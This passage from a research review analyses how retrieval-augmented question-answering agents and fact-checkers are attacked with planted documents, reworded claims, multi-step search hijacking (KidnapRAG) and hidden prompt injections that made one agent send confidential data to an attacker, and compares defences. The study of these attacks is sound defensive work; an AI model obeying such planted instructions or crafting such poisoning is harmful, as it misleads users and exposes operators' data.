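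Korn tested neither joint training nor KBLaM. He knew of no earlier work that had tested planted documents on search loops, multi-agent debate or recursive models. Verifact's agents and SUCEA's repeated searches had already provided some evidence on model-directed search for reworded claims.

### One planted document against four systems

Korn used 921 questions from Natural Questions and a corpus of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. He kept only questions for which the dense retriever Contriever ranked a correct source in its top ten results, so every system had genuine evidence available. This favours designs that compare sources. A language model then removed questions whose intended wrong answer was also valid. GPT-5-mini did all the reading and answering, so differences between the systems do not come from the choice of model.

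The single-pass system put the ten retrieved passages into one prompt. The agent could run any number of searches, each returning ten passages, and could also fetch a particular document. The debate system reimplemented MADAM-RAG, which gives each of the ten passages to a separate instance of the model. The instances answer, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Another instance then writes the final answer. Because the debate system searches only once, it is no more tightly coupled to retrieval than the single-pass system. For the recursive model, Korn took the first 100 results and added all the remaining passages from the same Wikipedia articles, which typically produced about 2,600 passages.

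Each attack added one document per question, and both promoted the same wrong answer. One document was a plain false passage of 80 to 120 words in an encyclopedic style, with no attempt to make it rank highly. The other followed CorruptRAG-AK, a close relative of the CorruptRAG-AS attack in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It restated the question to rank highly and presented the correct answer as out of date. Neither document was written for a search loop or any other particular system.

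Both attack columns below give clean-conditioned ASR.

| System | Accuracy without attack | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG-AK | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% | 6.4 s |
| Agent loop | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% | 11.0 s |
| Multi-agent debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% | 336.9 s |
| Recursive model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 s |

Under CorruptRAG-AK, the gaps between systems are too large to be sampling error, except the gap between debate and the agent loop. Three of the four systems were almost equally accurate without an attack, so accuracy alone does not explain the differences in ASR.

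Of the two strongest systems, the recursive model resisted CorruptRAG-AK better, but the agent had the lower ASR against plain false passages, partly because the plain passage reached it less often. Contriever returned the passage in the first search for about 61.5% of questions, while the recursive model's much larger context contained it for 94.5%. Among questions where the passage was present and the system had been right beforehand, the ASR was 14.9% for the agent, 16.1% for the recursive model and 49.3% for the single pass. The difference between the agent and the recursive model is well within the margin of error.

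Some questions were easy to attack and others hard, whatever the system's design. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded against all four systems on 119 questions and against none on 114. The correct answers had a median length of 15 characters in the first group and 56 in the second. Korn suggests that a name or date is easier to replace with a plausible falsehood than a multi-part explanation is.

The choice of generator could change these results. Thornton tested five language models and found that attack success ranged from 46.7% with GPT-5.3 to 93.3% with Llama 4. That is a spread of 46.6 points, compared with 58 points between Korn's most and least vulnerable systems. A model better at judging sources might narrow the gap between a single pass and a loop. GPT-5-mini had also probably learned many of the answers in training, which would lower attack success for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

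### Wrong answers and undecided ones

The ASR figures combine two outcomes that matter differently to a user. GPT-5-mini also judged every response, sorting them by type, and agreed with human labels on 86.5% of a sample of 384. The table merges GPT-5-mini's categories and shows the responses to all 921 questions under CorruptRAG-AK.

| System | Correct | Both answers given, no choice made | Wrong | No answer |
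|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 16.5% | 10.9% | 72.6% | 0.1% |
| Agent loop | 51.5% | 18.2% | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Multi-agent debate | 26.8% | 52.2% | 1.5% | 19.4% |
| Recursive model | 69.1% | 1.5% | 29.2% | 0.2% |

Korn defines a successful attack as a response that contains the attacker's answer and does not produce the correct one. His counts show that he treated most undecided responses, which listed both answers, as successes. He reports 478 successes against the debate system, but the judge labelled only 14 of its responses wrong, so almost all the other successes must have been undecided. By the same reasoning, at least 153 of the 423 successes against the agent were undecided.

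The agent and the recursive model therefore gave a single, wrong answer equally often, on 29% of questions. The recursive model still did better under attack because it gave more correct answers and more of its errors were unrelated to the attack. Without a planted document, it was wrong on 6.8% of questions and the agent on 2.3%. But most of the 19-point gap between their ASRs comes from how often the agent presented both answers. Presenting both is a useful warning to a reader who can check the sources, but a program that needs a single answer cannot use it.

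The debate results probably reflect this implementation more than the idea of debate. Even without an attack, the system left 29.6% of questions undecided and gave no answer to 11.7%. Its final stage is meant to list all correct answers, which makes it easy to include a false one. When asked about the origin of the name Marilyn, seven instances supported the right origin and one supported the planted origin, and the final response listed both. Korn's version also differs from the published description of MADAM-RAG, in which the instances read summaries of each other's answers instead of the answers themselves.

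### Ranking higher and persuading better

CorruptRAG-AK could outperform the plain passage because retrievers return it more often or because it misleads the generator more often once retrieved. To separate these effects, Korn takes the set $\mathcal{Q}_\cap$ of questions for which both documents were retrieved in their respective runs, and compares the attacks on that set:

$$\text{Content effect} = \mathrm{ASR}_{AK}(\mathcal{Q}_\cap) - \mathrm{ASR}_{plain}(\mathcal{Q}_\cap)$$

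$$\text{Retrieval effect} = \left(\mathrm{ASR}_{AK} - \mathrm{ASR}_{plain}\right) - \text{Content effect}$$

The rates in this calculation include questions that the systems got wrong without an attack. With a single pass, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 83.0% of questions and the plain passage on 32.8%, a gap of 50.2 points. On the questions where Contriever returned the plain passage, it succeeded 52.1% of the time. Contriever returned the CorruptRAG-AK document for practically every question, so these questions are almost exactly $\mathcal{Q}_\cap$. The content effect was 32.2 points, so CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on about 84.3% of them. The remaining 18.0 points of the gap are the retrieval effect.

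A rough check gives a similar figure. If Contriever had always retrieved the plain passage, and the passage had succeeded as often as it did when retrieved, its ASR would have risen from 32.8% to 52.1%, a gain of 19.3 points from retrieval alone.

| System | Total gap (points) | Retrieval effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 50.2 | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| Agent loop | 34.5 | 4.3 | 30.2 |
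| Multi-agent debate | 17.7 | 19.5 | −1.8 |
| Recursive model | 8.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

The agent's first search returned the plain passage about as often as the single pass did, but the passage misled the agent so rarely that returning it more often would have made little difference. The agent's small retrieval effect therefore does not show that its searches are hard to manipulate. The recursive model's retrieval effect is close to zero because its context nearly always contained the plain passage anyway.

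Korn attributes most of the content effect to the way CorruptRAG-AK discredits other sources. That is plausible, but the two documents also differ in length and probably in position. A document that restates the question tends to rank near the top, so it may come before any genuine passage in the generator's input. In all three examples that Korn prints, the planted document went to the first of the ten debating instances, which suggests that it ranked first. Comparing two documents with the same opening and length would show how much the discrediting adds.

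In the debate system, the content effect was indistinguishable from zero. Each instance starts with a single passage, so list position does not affect how the instance reads it, and there are no other sources in view for the passage to discredit. But the plain passage and CorruptRAG-AK each succeeded on about half of the questions where they were retrieved, so the debate system did not resolve either contradiction well.

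### How the tighter designs might resist

An agent that searches again can find corroboration. When asked who became chief executive of Wipro in 2016, the agent found several documents naming Abidali Neemuchwala and one naming Rishad Premji, and it gave the name that most of them supported. The single-pass system answered "Rishad Premji", although its prompt included at least one genuine source.

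The loop may therefore have helped more by prompting the model to compare sources than by finding additional ones. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of which documents the agent consulted for each answer, which Korn's analysis does not use. He also planted only one document per question. If several planted documents supported each other, an agent searching for corroboration could find the attacker's version instead.

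Two other mechanisms could explain the recursive model's results. One is dilution. The recursive model's planted document was one of roughly 2,600 passages, compared with one of ten for the single pass. The effective difference is smaller, because most of the 2,600 passages belong to related articles and don't address the question. Dilution should depend on how many passages state the correct answer, and a larger context probably contains more of those.

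The other mechanism is comparison by program, in which the model can write code to collect every passage that mentions the subject and then check whether they agree. In the example about the name Marilyn, the model rejected the planted origin as an isolated claim that the surrounding text did not support. The layout may have helped, since Korn sorted the passages by article and the planted one came at the end of its group.

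The experiment cannot separate these mechanisms because the recursive model had both the larger context and the code, and no other system had either. The obvious control would put the same 2,600 passages into a single prompt, but about 90% of the contexts exceed GPT-5-mini's limit of 128,000 tokens, and their median length is about 212,000. Korn proposes repeating the test with a model that can read a million tokens at once, or giving the single pass and the agent 50 or 100 passages to see how much volume alone contributes.

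He also argues that dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger context contained the plain false passage more often and the system was still more robust than the single pass. This argument is weak, since a passage can appear more often and still be more heavily outnumbered when it does. The agent's results are better evidence, because it did as well as the recursive model against plain false passages that reached the model, with only ten passages per search. Resisting a simple contradiction therefore does not require a very large context, though one might still help against text that discredits the competing passages.

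The two designs differ more in running cost than in robustness. Korn estimates that the agent costs about a tenth of a cent per question and the recursive model six cents. These are order-of-magnitude figures because he did not log the exact usage.

### Repeating the attacker's framing

When the agent gave a wrong answer under CorruptRAG-AK, it repeated the attacker's framing 63% of the time, compared with 39% for the recursive model and 34% for the single pass. Korn measured this by searching the wrong answers for three stock phrases that the attack uses to cast doubt on other sources. None of the debate system's 14 wrong answers contained such a phrase, but with so few answers the true rate could be as high as 23%.

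Korn concludes that the loop amplifies the framing, because repeated searching gives the model more opportunities to absorb it. A simpler explanation is that the agent tends to describe its search, while the single pass sometimes answers with just a name, and a longer response has more room for a stock phrase. Another is that the agent gave far fewer wrong answers, and those may come from the questions where the framing was most convincing. In total, the agent repeated the framing in fewer responses than the single pass did, about 170 compared with about 227.

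The finding still matters to users because a wrong answer that comes with a reason to distrust other sources may discourage them from checking those sources.

### Reading the documents separately

A search loop places everything the model has read in one memory, so each document can affect how the model interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that removes that influence by dividing the retrieved passages into separate groups, having a language model answer from each group alone, and combining the answers.

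For multiple-choice questions, the system combines the answers from separate passages by majority vote, and we can prove when planted passages cannot change the result. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and reads each one alone. An attacker who plants one passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage, leaving nine. If six of those nine produce answer A, two produce B and one produces C, A leads by four votes. The planted passage can add only one vote to B, so A wins whatever that passage contains. In general, the leading answer is safe when its margin among the remaining genuine passages exceeds the number of planted ones.

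Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly and for which this proof holds. With Mistral-7B as the model, RobustRAG answered 81% of multiple-choice questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 71% against one planted passage in ten. Certified accuracy is a stronger kind of result than an ASR because it covers every possible planted text, including one written by an attacker who knows the whole system.

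Free-text answers are harder to count, since a simple vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each response, counts each keyword once per response, and has the model write a final answer from the frequent ones without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities of each possible next word across the separate groups. On short-answer questions, certified accuracy was between 26% and 38%. Actual attacks did much less damage than the worst case, succeeding at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 97% against an undefended system.

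Larger groups let the model combine more information, but a planted passage then spoils a larger share of the groups. A single group of all ten passages is the same as an ordinary single pass. Groups of three restored all seven points of ordinary accuracy that one version of RobustRAG had lost, but they lowered certified accuracy.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliabilityRAG* that reducing answers to keywords or probabilities loses information. Their system also has the model answer from each document separately, but then uses another model to test each pair of answers for contradiction. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other and passes those documents to the generator in full.

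If the contradiction test made no mistakes, this method would keep exactly the genuine documents whenever they were a majority. The proof by Shen and colleagues allows for mistakes, but it requires that at most a fifth of the documents be planted and that the system retrieve enough documents. The contradiction model they chose was about 91% accurate on an ordinary test set and 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

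When two sets are equally large, Shen and colleagues prefer the one with higher-ranked documents because, they argue, search engine developers have spent decades making the top places hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can control rank. That assumption is safer for a private collection without such protection, such as the security company's documents in Thornton's test.

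### How many planted documents a majority can tolerate

Instead of dividing the documents into separate groups, a system can form every possible subset of a given size. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, use this approach and give the condition under which most subsets are free of planted text. With $K$ retrieved documents, $\varepsilon$ of them planted, and subsets of size $n$, the condition is

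$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

where $\binom{K}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ documents from $K$. With 10 documents in subsets of 3, there are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ subsets. One planted document leaves 9 clean ones, which form $\binom{9}{3} = 84$ clean subsets, or 70%. Two planted documents leave $\binom{8}{3} = 56$, or 47%, so the clean subsets are no longer a majority. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, always with 10 documents.

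| Subset size | All subsets | Clean with 1 planted | Clean with 2 planted | Clean with 3 planted | Most planted documents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 36 | 28 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 126 | 70 | 35 | 1 |

With larger subsets, the system tolerates fewer planted documents because each one appears in more subsets. Reading documents one at a time is the most robust choice but prevents the model from combining facts from two sources.

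Tan and colleagues turn each subset into a vector and compare the vectors, rather than taking a vote on answers. They select the subset whose vector lies closest to more than half of all the subsets, then average the vectors of its documents and give the average to the generator. They prove a limit on how far planted documents can move this average, but that does not guarantee a correct answer. The proof also requires the vectors of clean subsets to cluster together, away from those of subsets with planted text. Tan and colleagues play down this requirement in the main text, but acknowledge in the appendix that no method of this kind can guarantee a clean selection without it.

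In practice the method did better than its guarantee. In one test, the system retrieved 20 documents, 4 of them planted, and used subsets of 3. Just under half of the possible subsets (560 of 1,140) are clean, meaning they contain no planted document, and the share is lower still with subsets of 4 or 5. Even so, the attack succeeded on at most 3% of questions. The planted documents probably differed enough from the genuine ones to stand out even without a majority of clean subsets. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to make them more similar.

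A low ASR can also come with a large loss of correct answers. With GPT-5-mini on Natural Questions, Tan and colleagues report that a CorruptRAG attack succeeded on only 2% of questions, but their system answered just 47% correctly. Korn's agent used the same model, dataset and retriever, and answered 51.5% correctly despite a far higher ASR. The comparison is rough, because Korn had removed questions for which the retriever found no good evidence. Tan and colleagues also had to use a smaller model, Llama3-8B, to convert the averaged vector back into text for GPT-5-mini, which may have reduced accuracy. Even without an attack, their system answered only 51% of questions correctly, so planted documents don't explain most of its errors.

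### When genuine evidence is scarce or spread out

A clean subset may not contain the answer. Suppose that only one of the nine genuine documents contains it, and that the system votes on answers from all 120 subsets of 3. The formula shows a clean majority of 70%, or 84 subsets, but only 28 of these include the useful document. The other 56 contain nothing relevant. Another 28 subsets include the planted document without the useful one, and 8 include both. If the model declines to answer from irrelevant text, the vote is tied at 28 to 28, and the 8 subsets with both documents decide it.

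Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider robustness achievable only when useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. The supply of correct texts mattered in the same way in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

A different problem arises when no single document contains the whole answer to a question. On HotpotQA, the method of Tan and colleagues held the success rate of PoisonedRAG to 3% with Mistral-7B, but accuracy under attack was only 37%. In the same test, RobustRAG kept accuracy at 56%, but 24% of the attacks succeeded. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and applying the isolated reading to each. A model would then have to decide what to ask next, often based on an earlier answer, so a false answer at one step could misdirect later searches.

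## What tight coupling newly exposes

In a system that searches once, an attacker can affect what the search returns and how the generator reads it. If the model plans its own searches, the attacker can also affect which questions it asks, where it looks next and when it stops. Attacks written for single-pass systems often fail against this kind of planning, but attacks aimed at the plan recover most of the lost success rate. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared fact-checkers that split a claim into sub-questions with one that searched once. At the highest planting rate in the main comparison, ordinary planted evidence succeeded 12 to 15 percentage points less often against the fact-checkers that split the claim. The difference was only 2 to 6 points for evidence written to answer the sub-questions.

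### What an attacker can reach at each stage

Suppose a fact-checker that plans its own searches receives the claim "Zinc cures colds". The wording of the claim shapes the first query, as in simpler designs. The system then splits the claim into sub-questions, such as whether trials have tested zinc and whether patients who took it recovered sooner. An attacker who can guess these questions can plant a separate document for each.

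In the loop that Mishra and colleagues describe, a planted page can influence every later query and the decision to stop searching. The page might prompt a search that the user's claim would never have led to. It might also end the search too early by looking conclusive, or prolong it by raising new questions. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows that a tampered retriever can keep an agent searching, making it more expensive to run, without any change to the corpus.

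Any page the model reads along the way may also contain instructions addressed to the model.

### Claims rewritten to misdirect the search

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacks fact-checkers that search the web by changing only the claim. Some rewrites misdirect the search, for instance by replacing names with descriptions or adding background details that dilute the keywords. Others disrupt the model's reasoning with irrelevant true statements, nested clauses or double negatives. A third class turns a claim that takes one step to check into one that takes several.

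In an invented example of the third class, "zinc" becomes "the metal that coats galvanised steel" and "colds" becomes "the illness that rhinoviruses most often cause". A planning system must first identify the metal and the illness before it can look for trials, which gives it more steps at which to fail. If it gets each of the three steps right 90% of the time, independently, it completes all three only 73% of the time. A single-pass system would probably do worse, because it can't look up the intermediate facts separately.

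The test used 1,642 claims from MOCHEG, a fact-checking dataset. GPT-4o rewrote each claim and revised it for up to ten rounds against a stand-in fact-checker, GPT-4o-search-preview. Ou and colleagues then gave the rewrites to three other systems. HiSS splits a claim into sub-claims and checks each through a series of questions. LEMMA writes several search queries and adds the results to the model's reasoning. DEFAME decides which tools to use and how far to search as it goes. The attacker didn't need to query these systems while developing the rewrites, whereas CAMOUFLAGE made up to ten attempts on each target.

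| System | ASR, DECEIVE-AFC | Highest ASR, character-level edits |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 36.6% | – |
| HiSS | 19.5% | 8.5% (look-alike characters) |
| LEMMA | 18.8% | 12.1% (digits and symbols for letters) |
| DEFAME | 31.4% | 8.9% (digits and symbols for letters) |

Ou and colleagues do not state the denominator of their attack success rates precisely, but their figures suggest that they counted only claims classified correctly before the attack. The stand-in's accuracy fell by 33.1 points from 90.5%, and 33.1/90.5 is 36.6%. Claims for which the attack found no valid rewrite stayed in the test in their original wording, so the rewrites themselves may have worked more often than these rates suggest. The comparison with character-level edits gives DECEIVE-AFC an advantage, because Ou and colleagues describe no similar process of revising those edits after a failure.

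During revision, a language model trained to judge implication checked that the original and the rewrite each implied the other. When Ou and colleagues turned off the checks on meaning at this stage, the stand-in gave wrong verdicts about as often (43.3% of claims, compared with 42.1% with the checks on), but valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. Nearly half of the wrong verdicts then came from rewrites that failed the final validity test. That test required only that the rewrite not contradict the original, and people reviewed the cases that had failed the stricter test used during revision. A vaguer or more tentative claim can pass a test for contradiction, so these successes depend partly on the reviewers' judgement, as CAMOUFLAGE's hedged rewrites depended on its annotators'.

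The attack's success rate was highest against DEFAME, which adapts its search the most, but DEFAME was also the most accurate of the three before the attack, and the systems differ in other ways. Ou and colleagues don't report success rates for each class of rewriting or how much evidence the systems retrieved. The systems' explanations changed more when an attack succeeded, which Ou and colleagues take as a sign that the attack disrupted the use of evidence, but a system that reverses its verdict has to give a different explanation anyway. The results show that meaning-preserving rewrites transfer between search-based fact-checkers, but not that they work by corrupting the queries.

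### Planted evidence for each sub-question

DEFAME was also a target in experiments by He and colleagues, who left the claim unchanged and planted evidence. Their other main target was InFact, which writes explicit sub-questions and searches for an answer to each. They give the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Planted evidence aimed at the whole claim might say that his friends confirm the letter is real. But a system that searches for where the story first appeared can find a genuine page tracing it to Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple. That one answer can settle the verdict, even if planted text has misled the system on other sub-questions.

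Fact2Fiction, an attack designed by He and colleagues, uses a language model to predict up to ten of these sub-questions, choose false answers that fit together, and write short pieces of evidence for each. The fact-checker publishes an explanation with its verdict, so the attacker submits the claim before planting any evidence and learns which facts decided the verdict. The attacker can then plant evidence that directly contradicts those facts, and devote most of it to the sub-questions that mattered.

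He and colleagues tested this on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims, each with its own collection of evidence from Google Search. The collections average 823 items, so a planting rate of 1% is about 8 items per claim, and 8% is about 66. All three systems in the table used GPT-4o-mini, and Simple searches once, using the claim itself as the query. The figures are clean-conditioned ASRs over 265 to 274 claims per system, and an attack counts as successful only if it flips the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

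| System and attack | 1% planted | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 40.9% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 43.1% | 42.3% | 45.3% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 54.5% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Simple, PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 49.4% | 54.7% | 57.4% |
| Simple, Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 53.2% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

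PoisonedRAG, whose planted evidence addresses the whole claim, gained little against DEFAME and InFact from planting more than 2%. More copies of the same message did not answer the remaining sub-questions. Fact2Fiction continued to gain. At 1%, it did slightly better against InFact than against Simple, but the 2.6-point gap is within the margin of error. Splitting up the claim therefore lost most of its protective effect against an attacker who anticipated it, but it did not make the systems clearly more vulnerable than a single search would.

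The published explanations helped the attacker most when it could plant little evidence. At a 1% poisoning rate, spreading the evidence evenly over the sub-questions, instead of following the explanation's emphasis, lowered the success rate from 42.4% to 34.6% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% on InFact, about the same as PoisonedRAG's. At that rate the attacker has eight items for as many as ten sub-questions, so an even spread can leave less than one for each. At 8%, spreading the evidence evenly lowered the success rate by only 3 to 4 points. Using the explanation to choose which facts to contradict added only 1.5 to 2.6 points at the lowest rate. An operator could withhold explanations to make the attack harder, but users could not then check the reasoning.

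Changing the retriever made little difference. At a planting rate of 1%, replacing the default retriever, GTE-1.5, with Qwen-3 changed Fact2Fiction's success rate against DEFAME from 42.4% to 40.9% and left its rate against InFact at 46.0%. All three retrievers that He and colleagues tried are dense, so these results do not show how BM25 would perform. The model that reads the evidence mattered more. When Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o-mini, Fact2Fiction succeeded against DEFAME only about 25% of the time at the same planting rate.

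### Planted pages that choose the next search

Fact2Fiction anticipates the system's plan, whereas *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the plan while the agent is following it, using a sequence of planted documents. The first document matches a search the agent is likely to make and directs it to an unusual topic on which only the attacker has published. Later documents keep the agent on that topic, and the last supplies the attacker's answer. A system that searches only once could not follow this sequence.

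Choi and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on HotpotQA, each with two language models. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching, while WebThinker is designed for models trained to reason at length. KidnapRAG produced the attacker's answer in 39% and 64% of cases with ReAct and in 51% and 23% with WebThinker. PoisonedRAG did so in only 4% to 9% of cases, although its documents were made equally easy to retrieve. Part of that gap may come from the attacker's chosen answer, a fixed harmful statement unrelated to the question. An agent can recognise such a statement as out of place more easily than a plausible wrong date.

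KidnapRAG's success depended largely on spreading its content across a sequence of documents. Putting the same content into a single document reduced its success rate from 39% to 12% in one ReAct test and from 51% to 6% in one WebThinker test. Diverting the search was enough to reduce accuracy. In the same ReAct test, removing the last document reduced the attacker's success to zero, but only 24% of responses had the correct answer, compared with 68% without an attack.

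Several commercial services show users the searches their agents make, which helps an attacker write the first document. When the attacker could not see these searches, KidnapRAG's success rate against WebThinker on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 38% with one model and stayed at 23% with the other. Hiding the searches may make the attack less successful, but it does not prevent it.

### Instructions hidden in the pages

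A planted page can also contain instructions aimed at the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes this vulnerability to many applications combining a developer's instructions and text from other sources in one input, with no reliable boundary between them. Single-pass systems have the same weakness, but an agent can do more than write a wrong answer. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions on a website made an agent with search tools retrieve confidential company data and send it to the attacker's server. It also cites a large survey of real web pages in which most such instructions were invisible to human readers.

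An agent that reads more pages may come across more of these instructions, but the early measurements did not test this. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% of the time. InjecAgent placed the instruction only in the result of the agent's first tool call, so it did not measure whether an agent becomes easier or harder to redirect later in its work.

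### Whether more searching finds the truth

Repeated searching can also find evidence against a planted page. Suppose each search has a 10% chance of returning the planted page and a 30% chance of returning a page that refutes it, and that all these events are independent. The table shows what the model will have read.

| Pages read | After one search | After five searches |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page only | 7% | 7% |
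| Both pages | 3% | 34% |
| Refutation only | 27% | 49% |
| Neither | 63% | 10% |

Going from one search to five raises the chance that the model reads the planted page from 10% to 41%, but the chance that it reads the page without the refutation stays at about 7%. The increase comes from cases where the model reads both and must resolve the conflict. If it resolves every conflict correctly, the extra searches do not help the attacker. If it accepts the planted page's claim in half of them, the attack succeeds in 8.5% of cases after one search and 24% after five, even though correct answers also become more common.

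Korn's finding that a search loop halved the success of one planted document is consistent with this account. The first results nearly always included both the stronger of his planted documents and a correct source, so further searches could add little hostile text but could find more support for the right answer.

A system can reach the wrong verdict even when most of the evidence it retrieves is genuine. When He and colleagues planted 1% of the evidence, planted items made up only a quarter of what InFact retrieved, compared with about two thirds for DEFAME, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often against InFact. The planted evidence that InFact retrieved may have been concentrated on the sub-questions that decided the verdict.

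Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, tested whether planted text can override genuine evidence in the same prompt. Their attacker collects web pages that contradict the desired verdict, then revises a false passage until a trial run produces that verdict despite those pages. They planted one to five such passages per claim in four fact-checking datasets, and GPT-4o read the top ten results in a single pass. One planted passage reversed 21% to 48% of the verdicts, depending on the dataset, and five reversed 59% to 82%. A reversal means a switch to the opposite of the system's verdict before the attack, which was not necessarily correct. The genuine passages may not all have addressed the claim, so a single planted passage did not necessarily outweigh nine refutations.

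ReAct agents were still vulnerable even though they could rephrase their queries and search again. The attack's success rate against them rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as the number of planted passages grew. Wu and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the agents' tendency to settle on a confident answer when the evidence conflicts. In this test, they planted passages for all the claims at once instead of one claim at a time, so the rates do not show whether repeated searching did better or worse than a single pass.

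A defense similar to RobustRAG's, a majority vote over verdicts reached from each passage separately, often made the attack more successful, especially on scientific claims. This is probably because many genuine passages support neither verdict, while every planted passage clearly supports one. Grouping related passages and scoring each group worked better but did not stop the attack.

Contrary evidence can also be hard to find, or may not exist. *Security of Deep Research Agents* reports on SafeSearch, a test that added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 cases. The highest attack success rate against any agent was 90.5%, and falsehoods that were hard to verify did the most harm. More searching helps against a careless falsehood on a well-documented subject, but it helps much less when the attacker has written text to counter the available evidence or when there is hardly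 any.

### A falsehood spread over several documents

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread each falsehood over five documents of mostly harmless text. They used the same datasets, retrievers and generators as in their earlier factorial experiment, where planted passages openly promoted the wrong answer. The table compares the effects on ASR in the two experiments, in percentage points. A dash means the effect was not among the five largest.

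| Change in the design | Direct attack | Falsehood spread over five documents |
|---|---|---|
| Graph retrieval instead of BM25 | −14.3 | −6.4 |
| Dense retrieval instead of BM25 | −7.3 | – |
| Five retrieved documents instead of two | – | +7.6 |
| A second database | −4.4 | −8.4 |
| Planted text in two databases instead of one | +6.2 | +11.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | +8.8 |

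When the falsehood was split into five pieces, the type of retriever mattered less than it had against the direct attack, and the number of retrieved documents mattered more. A prompt with two documents can hold only two of the pieces, while a prompt with five can hold them all. Retrieving more documents therefore helped the attacker when the extra ones came from a source the attacker could write to. Adding a second, clean database helped the defender about twice as much as it had against the direct attack. But when the attacker planted text in both databases, the attack's success rate was 2.6 points higher than with a single poisoned database.

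Whether further searching helps depends on where the extra documents come from. An agent that returns to the same open collection may gather more pieces of the same falsehood and treat their agreement as confirmation. Because Pereira and colleagues tested only single-pass systems, they did not measure how often this would happen when an agent searches repeatedly. Their regression also compares system designs within each attack, so it does not show whether the spread-out attack succeeds more often overall than the direct one.

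The five documents are also harder to filter one at a time. The researchers scored each sentence for signs of manipulation, such as openly stating the false answer, and most sentences in the spread-out attack looked normal, partly because the attack is designed to state the false answer openly as little as possible.

### Checks inside the loop

Choi and colleagues tested three defences applied every time the agent retrieved text. Sandwich repeats the user's task after the retrieved text, Spotlighting marks that text as data, and RAGDefender filters out suspicious documents. The table shows KidnapRAG's success rate on HotpotQA.

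| Agent and model | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 28% | 28% | 47% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 66% | 22% | 40% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% | 14% | 20% | 4% |

All three defences lowered the attacker's success rate for WebThinker, but the results for ReAct were mixed. Lowering that rate did not always restore correct answers. With Llama, Spotlighting cut the attacker's success from 64% to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 20% to 11%. The agent may have ignored the final instruction after earlier documents had led it away from the question. With QwQ, RAGDefender brought correct answers back to 67%, close to the 71% without an attack.

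He and colleagues tested a filter that groups the results of each search and discards unusually similar ones. At a planting rate of 1%, it lowered Fact2Fiction's success from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. It worked better against PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts resemble one another more. With the filter in place, Fact2Fiction still caused some kind of wrong verdict on about 47% of claims for both systems, because it often led them to answer that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting.

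None of these defences checks whether a query still serves the user's question or whether a source is credible. Ou and colleagues proposed detecting and correcting faulty queries and unreliable evidence but did not test the proposal. Choi and colleagues left for future work both estimating source credibility and checking consistency between steps.

Checking queries would probably work better against some of these attacks than others. KidnapRAG makes the agent search for topics unrelated to the original question, which simply comparing each query with that question might catch. Fact2Fiction's evidence answers sub-questions the fact-checker chose itself, so every query would pass. Stopping it would require judging the sources, and AVeriTeC's evidence comes from nearly 400,000 of them, including sites where anyone can post.

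## What baseline accuracy does and does not predict

A fact-checker's accuracy before an attack is a poor guide to how often the attack will fool it. Among the four systems that CAMOUFLAGE attacked with reworded claims, the less accurate ones tended to lose more of their correct verdicts, but that pattern depends almost entirely on ClaimBuster. Among the three targets of DECEIVE-AFC, the most accurate one lost the most. Korn's planted documents targeted three systems that were all about 92% accurate beforehand, yet their success rate on questions the systems had answered correctly ranged from 24% to 82%.

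### Why accuracy and robustness may or may not go together

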